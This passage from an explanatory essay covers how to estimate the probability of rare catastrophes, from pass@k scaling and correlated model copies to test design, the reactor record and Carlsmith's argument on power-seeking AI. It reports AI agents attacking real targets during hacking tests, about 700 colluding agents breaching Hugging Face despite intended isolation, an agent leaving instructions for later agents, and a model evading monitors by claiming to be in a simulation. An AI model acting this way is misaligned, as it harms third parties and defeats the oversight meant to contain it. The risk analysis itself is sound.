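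On any single problem, the results followed the basic formula, and the chance that every try had failed fell exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over the problems, this chance fell much more slowly. The negative logarithm of the average success rate followed a *power law*, meaning that it was proportional to n^(−b), where n is the number of tries and b is a constant for each model. This logarithm is close to the failure rate once most problems are solved.

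Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in difficulty. Each problem has its own success rate per try, and some of these rates are extremely low. The easy problems are solved early, and the rest are solved so rarely that the average improves slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the number of problems with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. The gamma curve has this form near zero, with b equal to its shape parameter a.

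The fitted values of b ranged from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest, so the gamma example with a shape of 0.1 rises even more slowly than any of these. The table uses the fitted curves to calculate the share of problems that each model solves. For comparison, it also gives the share that a model would solve if it did equally well at 100 tries but found every problem equally hard:

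| Tries per problem | Smallest model | Smallest, equal difficulty | Largest model | Largest, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 47% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 32% | 73% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 98% | 87% | practically 100% |

The calculation for a catastrophe has the same form, with possible values of q in place of problems. Only one value of q is true, so the real chance of at least one success approaches 1 exponentially as attempts increase, as it does for a single problem. The analyst doesn't know the true value and has to average over all the possible ones.

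A power law is not guaranteed in other settings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that it appears partly because test writers choose problems of varied difficulty, and partly because researchers are more interested in results that form a neat pattern. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, add that some sets of problems may follow no power law, and that the law usually holds only for large numbers of tries. A curve fitted to a small test can predict too many successes if it picks up a part of the failure rate that falls quickly and misses a slower part that takes over later.

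Kazdan and colleagues estimate the distribution of success rates from the number of successes on each problem. They use more of their tries on the hardest problems, because with many tries, an easy problem is almost certain to be solved whether its success rate is 25% or 75%. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 tries per problem. They assume that each try starts afresh, so their predictions don't account for a model that learns from its failures. An attacker who does so could succeed much sooner than they predict.

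### Copies of one model

When many attempts come from copies of one AI model, they share much of what decides whether they succeed. All the copies have the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that largely determine what a model can do. If the model lacks the knowledge needed for some step, every copy lacks it. The chance that a copy succeeds is therefore better treated as one unknown, q, shared by all the copies, than as a separate unknown for each.

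Other things differ from copy to copy. One may have a better prompt, a useful tool or a poorly defended target. If these differences are independent, they average out, as in the case where one person in ten knew the method. Uncertainty about the model itself does not average out, because every copy shares the same model.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how alike copies can be. Their agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and placed bets on which of two answers to a question was true. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of about 0.70, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. Begin and colleagues convert a correlation ρ (rho) into an effective number of independent forecasters:

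effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten agents this gives about 1.4. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, also about 1.4, however many agents take part. In the experiment, the market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with anywhere from 5 to 40 agents, no better than one agent alone. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Mixing two families of models lowered it to about 0.40.

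Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to training on human preferences. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. They tested only small and medium-sized open models on two-answer questions, many of which relied on common misconceptions, and this may have made the errors more alike.

The effective number measures how much a group gains from averaging its members' judgments. It is not the number to use as N when calculating P. In the gamma example, the correlation between any two attempts is only 0.00001. The formula gives about 91,000 effective attempts, and so a P of 8.7%, but the correct P is 21%. A correlation of 0.00001 is far too small to notice in an ordinary test, yet with a million attempts it accompanies a fall in P from 63% to 21%.

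Using models from different companies makes attempts less alike, but they still have much in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models' errors are correlated, more strongly among larger models and among those from the same company. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with separately written programs, using AI agents as the programmers. Among pairs of programs in different programming languages where both programs sometimes failed, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs written by the same agent and in 87 of 158 pairs written by different agents.

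For an attacker, variety is worth more than copies. Suppose that each *kind* of attempt, meaning one model with one method, has a 10% chance of working, independently of the other kinds. If it works, each attempt of that kind succeeds with probability one in 100,000. A million attempts divided equally among the kinds give:

| Kinds of attempt | Attempts of each kind | λ | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10% |
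| 10 | 100,000 | 1 | 48% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 62% |

For the same number of attempts, ten kinds are almost five times as dangerous as one. Ten models that share weaknesses count as fewer than ten kinds. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

### When copies communicate

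Communication can turn many attempts into one larger attempt. The clearest example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in hacking tests, intending to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the intrusion to copies of two models. Its report did not give the number of agents, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

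It can be hard to say what N is. In this incident, an analyst could count tens of thousands of attempts, 700, or one. Treating the agents as 700 independent attempts would be wrong, because METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone.

If attackers in the reference case pool their efforts in teams of 1,000, N falls from a million to 1,000. λ stays at 1 only if each team is 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a single attacker. With six barriers, that means raising the pass probability at each from 0.1 to about 0.32. Pooling makes the attackers more dangerous if the teams do better than this and less dangerous if they do worse.

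A team is more likely to succeed than the same number of separate attackers if one member who gets past a barrier can open it for the rest. The team then fails at a barrier only if every member fails there. If each member has an independent 10% chance at each barrier, a team of ten passes each barrier with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and passes all six with probability 7.6%, compared with one in 100,000 for ten separate attackers. A team of 21 has an even chance of passing all six, and a team of 700 is practically certain to.

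This assumes that the pass probability of 0.1 reflects luck, which varies from member to member. The 0.1 might instead be the chance that the model can pass that barrier at all. Then either every copy can pass it or none can, and a team of 700 has the same one-in-a-million chance as a single agent of getting through all six barriers. The 700 agents in July were somewhere between these two cases. They were copies of only two models, but together they got further than any of them could have alone.

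## Estimating the probabilities and the number of attempts

For a real danger, nobody can look up the number of attempts or the chance that each barrier fails. An analyst has to estimate them from tests, records of past failures or somebody's judgment, and the errors in those sources can be far larger than any error in the formulas.

### Clean tests and the rule of three

The most direct way to measure q is to run many trials under safe conditions and count the successes. For a rare event the count is usually zero, which does not show that q is zero. If n independent trials each succeed with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is about e^(−nq), which is 5% when nq is 3. Any q above 3/n would therefore produce no successes less than 5% of the time, so when no trial succeeds, statisticians treat 3/n as the 95% upper bound on q.

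A tester needs three million trials without a success to show that q is below one in a million. Those trials would cost about $500 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy network. Even then, λ could be as high as 1 for a million real attempts, which would give a 63% chance of at least one success. To lower the upper bound on P to 1%, the tester needs about 300 trials without a success for every attempt that the defender expects.

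### Testing one barrier at a time

Testing the barriers separately appears to take far fewer trials. If 30 trials of one barrier produce no passes, the upper bound on its pass probability is 3/30, or 0.1. Six barriers take 180 trials, and multiplying their bounds gives 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This understates the evidence, because if each barrier let through one attempt in ten, the chance of no passes in 180 trials would be only about 1 in 170 million. If the tester combines the six records properly, five trials per barrier without a pass are enough for the one-in-a-million bound.

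Thirty trials can replace three million only if attempts pass a barrier at the same rate whether or not they have passed the earlier ones. Without this assumption, the chain rule requires testing each barrier on attempts that have already passed the earlier ones. Collecting 30 attempts that have passed five one-in-ten barriers means starting with about three million, as many as the direct test needed.

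Testers of AI agents get round this by starting the agent in a prepared state, as if it had already passed the earlier steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out how much such tests can prove when the agent fails every one. Their result holds only if an agent that really reaches a step is never more likely to pass it than one that starts there, whatever happened on the way, and the tests cannot show whether this is true. In one of their examples, a hidden condition holds in, say, 1% of campaigns and makes every try succeed. Multiplying the pass rates from separate tests of two steps suggests that one campaign in 10,000 passes both, but one in 100 does. Tests of single barriers cannot reveal such a common cause.

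The same record can also justify very different numbers of tries, depending on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. Suppose an agent fails ten times at each of four steps, and the developer wants at most a 1% chance that it ever completes all four. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate, at 97.5% confidence, that the developer can allow at least 169 tries at single steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress.

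If the agent is software, a tester can partly solve this problem by saving its state and copying it. Of 1,000 attempts at the first barrier of the reference case, about 100 pass. The tester copies each survivor ten times, sends the 1,000 copies to the second barrier, and repeats the process. Six rounds take 6,000 trials, and the copies keep whatever helped the originals pass earlier barriers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea within a single answer, shifting effort towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. Copying can still miss rare advantages. If one attempt in 100,000 has a stolen password, a first round of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including such an attempt.

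### Two measured rates

In 2026, two organisations published counts of how often AI agents attacked real targets during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* gives three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 47,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. AISI's *Incident Report* gives 10 runs out of 122 in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. That is about 1 in 12, with an interval from 1 in 25 to 1 in 7.

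The rates differ by a factor of almost 4,000, but they measure different things. Anthropic counted incidents, and one of its three consisted of four runs against the same company. Counting runs, as AISI did, gives six in 141,006, which halves the ratio between the rates. Anthropic also counted only successful break-ins, whereas AISI included failed attempts, such as an agent's effort to get malicious code into an open-source project.

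The conditions differed even more. AISI ran one hard challenge repeatedly and deliberately left internet access open. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's total covers many different evaluations. Its prompts said there was no internet access, which was false in the runs that went wrong. Both organisations had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

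The choice of model mattered too. Nine of the ten AISI runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models produced none. Anthropic later rebuilt the most worrying of its incidents as a simulation and tried several models in it:

| Test | Harmful runs or incidents | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations, several Claude models | 3 of 141,006 | 0.002% | 0.0004% to 0.006% |
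| AISI's challenge, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 | – | about 80% | – |
| Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | – | about 30% | – |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of the runs in one setting and four-fifths in another. The rate therefore depends on the conditions as much as on the model, and an analyst can't reliably apply it to ordinary use without adjustment. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

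The intervals are also too narrow because they assume independent runs, but one AISI agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. None of these runs was an attempt at catastrophe, so the rates could at most help estimate how often a model takes a harmful step, which is one barrier among several.

### Counting attempts

N is no easier to measure than q. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, thousands of times lower than the earlier rate. Most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, so the lower rate is a poor estimate of the rate in hacking tests. It would be just as wrong to multiply the rate from hacking tests by 481 million.

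Victims' reports are a poor guide to the number of attempts, N. Anthropic had been in touch with two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If defenders notice only one attempt in a hundred, N is a hundred times the number they record.

Comparing two independent searches gives an estimate of how many attempts both missed. Suppose one search finds 30 attempts and another finds 40, with 20 in common. The second found two-thirds of the attempts the first found, so its 40 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would make the total 60. The two searches found 50 between them, so about ten are missing. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its largest found the same three plus a fourth, which suggests that none are missing. But the method assumes that the searches miss incidents independently, and both used AI to read transcripts.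 When Anthropic tested a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning, they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. If both searches tend to miss the same incidents, the estimated total will be too low.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Jones and colleagues avoid the problem of zero counts by measuring the small chance that a question the chatbot almost always refuses will get a harmful answer. They call this chance the question's *elicitation probability*. They can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence directly from the probabilities the model gives each word. A test of 1,000 refused questions then yields 1,000 small probabilities instead of 1,000 identical refusals.

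The highest of these numbers carry most of the risk, and Jones and colleagues found that they grow in a regular way as the number of questions rises. In this invented example, the test has measured the first two rows:

| How rare the question is | Elicitation probability | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | −6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | −4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) | −2.67 |
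| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) | −1.78 |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% (forecast) | −1.19 |

The exponent shrinks by a third from the first row to the second, and the method assumes that it does the same with each further tenfold step. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory gives the assumption some support, since the largest values of many quantities follow one of a few standard curves.

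They tested the method on questions about making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast how dangerous the worst of up to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000. However, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the misses were off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

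The method also assumes that the questions in deployment resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt to the model, and leave this case for later work. They checked forecasts over about three orders of magnitude. A forecast from a thousand questions to a billion would span six, and nobody can yet verify one that long. For most barriers outside a language model, such as a locked door, there is no near miss to measure.

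*Importance sampling* makes a rare event common, then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance. The tester alters the model until the chance is one in ten, collects answers, and weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Here the weight is about 1 in 100,000. A thousand samples then contain about 100 harmful answers. Angell and colleagues alter the model by adjusting its internal activity, which requires access to its weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to rare failures such as an agent deleting a production database. The estimate will be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original would.

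The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate such risks without finding a single bad answer, by working out layer by layer how a model's internal activity is distributed over all its inputs. In its example, a catastrophic action needs 20 internal features to be active at once, each active 1% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities, as for independent barriers, gives 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to detect by sampling. But if a single condition switched on all 20 features, the probability could be as high as 1%.

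The practical results are still modest. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) found that importance sampling beat estimates from internal activity in small language models, and that both beat plain sampling. Their group, the Alignment Research Center, has since reported beating random sampling for wide networks with random weights in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, but it has yet to extend this to trained networks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method splits each sample of internal activity into two parts and recombines parts from different samples, so a thousand samples give up to a million combinations. These combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent, but the way the method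 prepares the data guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

### One chain, judged by hand

When no test is possible, people estimate each step by judgment and multiply. The best-known example for AI is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considers AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He gives six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

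| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that don't but are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
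| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. As in the four-layer argument by Cappelen and colleagues, the future is in effect a single attempt, so the probability of catastrophe is q.

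The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the main danger of this method the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination the next year.

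One successful outsider does not prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky has good reasons to distrust the method. People often forget to update on the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four of them is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. Assigning 50% to every stage therefore makes the product too low, as it did with the moderate optimist's four layers against extinction.

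People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 100%. If the true chance at each of six stages is 95%, the product is 74%, but someone who writes 80% each time gets 26%. The method also leaves out any route to the outcome that skips a listed stage. All three errors push the estimate down. An analyst can check for them by splitting the opposite outcome into stages too. If multiplying the probabilities of six steps to a catastrophe gives a tiny product, and doing the same for six steps to a safe future also gives a tiny product, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

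An entrant in an essay contest on AI risk argued that the bias runs the other way. The entrant asked 42 people interested in the subject to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's steps, then simulated 5,000 futures by choosing one person's answer at random for each step, as Sandberg and colleagues had done for alien civilisations. A calculation that ignored the spread of the answers gave a risk of 18.7%. In the simulation, about half the futures had a risk below 3%, about one in 20 had a risk of at least 50%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponded to a risk of 1.6%.

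This shows that a typical combination of answers gives a low risk, because one low number makes the product small and no high number can make up for it. It does not show that the 18.7% was too high. With a single attempt, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of q, which equals the product of the separate means if the uncertainties about the steps are independent. Shared uncertainty lowered P for alien civilisations and for the million attempts because those cases had many chances, but Carlsmith's argument has only one.

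The uncertainties are probably not independent, which matters more. Suppose six steps each have a true probability that is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. If the probabilities vary independently, a typical product is 0.07% and the mean is 1.6%. If they are all high or all low together, the mean is 27%. Someone who thinks AI is hard to control probably gives high figures for several of Carlsmith's steps. Combining different people's answers for different steps removes that correlation and so lowers the mean. Together, the two arguments give more reason to think that multiplied judgments are too low than too high.

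### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full risk as

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that a safety analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000. The possibility of error adds one in a million, which brings the total risk to about a thousand times the calculated figure. Improving the analysis until it gives one in a trillion would change the total by only 0.1%. Lowering the total much further requires making the analysis less likely to be wrong, for example by finding a second argument that does not share its assumptions.

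Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied this to the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. Calculation errors are fairly common in published work on catastrophes. Cappelen and colleagues counted five layers instead of four in one example, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest death toll did not match their own factors. A model can also be wrong when its arithmetic is right. In 1954, American scientists assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would play no part in the reaction, so they expected a test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15.

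The correction is large for Fouchier's estimate of the risk from his influenza laboratory. His upper figure for a laboratory with ten staff is about 3 in 100 billion per year. If there is even a 1% chance that the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby, 1 in 10,000, is right instead, the risk is about one in a million, more than 30,000 times his figure.

The possibility of an error in the argument can raise the risk by a smaller factor when there are many attempts, because an error affects all of them together, as in the example of the attack that may be impossible. Suppose that a million attempts each have a calculated q of one in a billion, with the same one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is wrong and that q is one in 1,000. If the argument is sound, P is only 0.1%. If it is flawed, a success is practically certain, which adds another 0.1%, for a total of 0.2%. The possibility of error,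 which multiplies the risk of a single attempt by about a thousand, therefore only doubles the risk of a million attempts.

### The reactor record

Nuclear power has one of the few long records for checking calculated probabilities of a rare disaster. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* used fault trees for two American plants and estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, the world's current total of about 440 power reactors would have a meltdown about every 45 years.

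By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Cores had melted at three sites: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, where three reactors melted after one tsunami. People who compare the record with the calculation disagree about what to count:

| What counts as an accident | Number | Rate per reactor-year up to March 2011 | Rate with about 20,000 reactor-years, by 2025 |
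|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a major meltdown | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors in those meltdowns | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Those reactors, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 2,500 |

By every count, accidents were 3 to 11 times as frequent as the *Reactor Safety Study* calculated. The strength of this evidence depends on which row is used. If the calculated rate were right for all reactors, three or more accidents would happen in 14,500 reactor-years about 4% of the time. Five or more independent accidents would happen about 0.1% of the time, but the three at Fukushima were not independent. Stopping the count just after an accident also makes the rate look high. Over the later total of about 20,000 reactor-years, the calculated rate gives an expected 1 accident, as in the reference case, and three or more would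 happen about 8% of the time.

Defenders of the calculation object to including Chernobyl because its Soviet design differed greatly from those of the plants in the study. Excluding it leaves two sites, but then the reactor-years from Soviet reactors of that type should be excluded too. Critics reply that plants are excluded only after they have accidents, when it is easy to find something special about them. Both points have some force, and there are too few accidents to show which side is right.

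Fukushima is the clearest evidence of an error in the model. The plant's defences were designed for a tsunami of at most about 6 metres, but the wave was about 14 metres high and flooded the emergency generators of several reactors at once. Safety analysts had mostly studied each reactor separately, and at Fukushima they had given little attention to flooding, so the calculation left out the sequence of failures that occurred.

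A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis had warned of this kind of problem in 1978. It could not tell whether the *Reactor Safety Study*'s probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The study could draw on years of records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for the barriers to an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic, so the margins of error for those dangers should be even wider.
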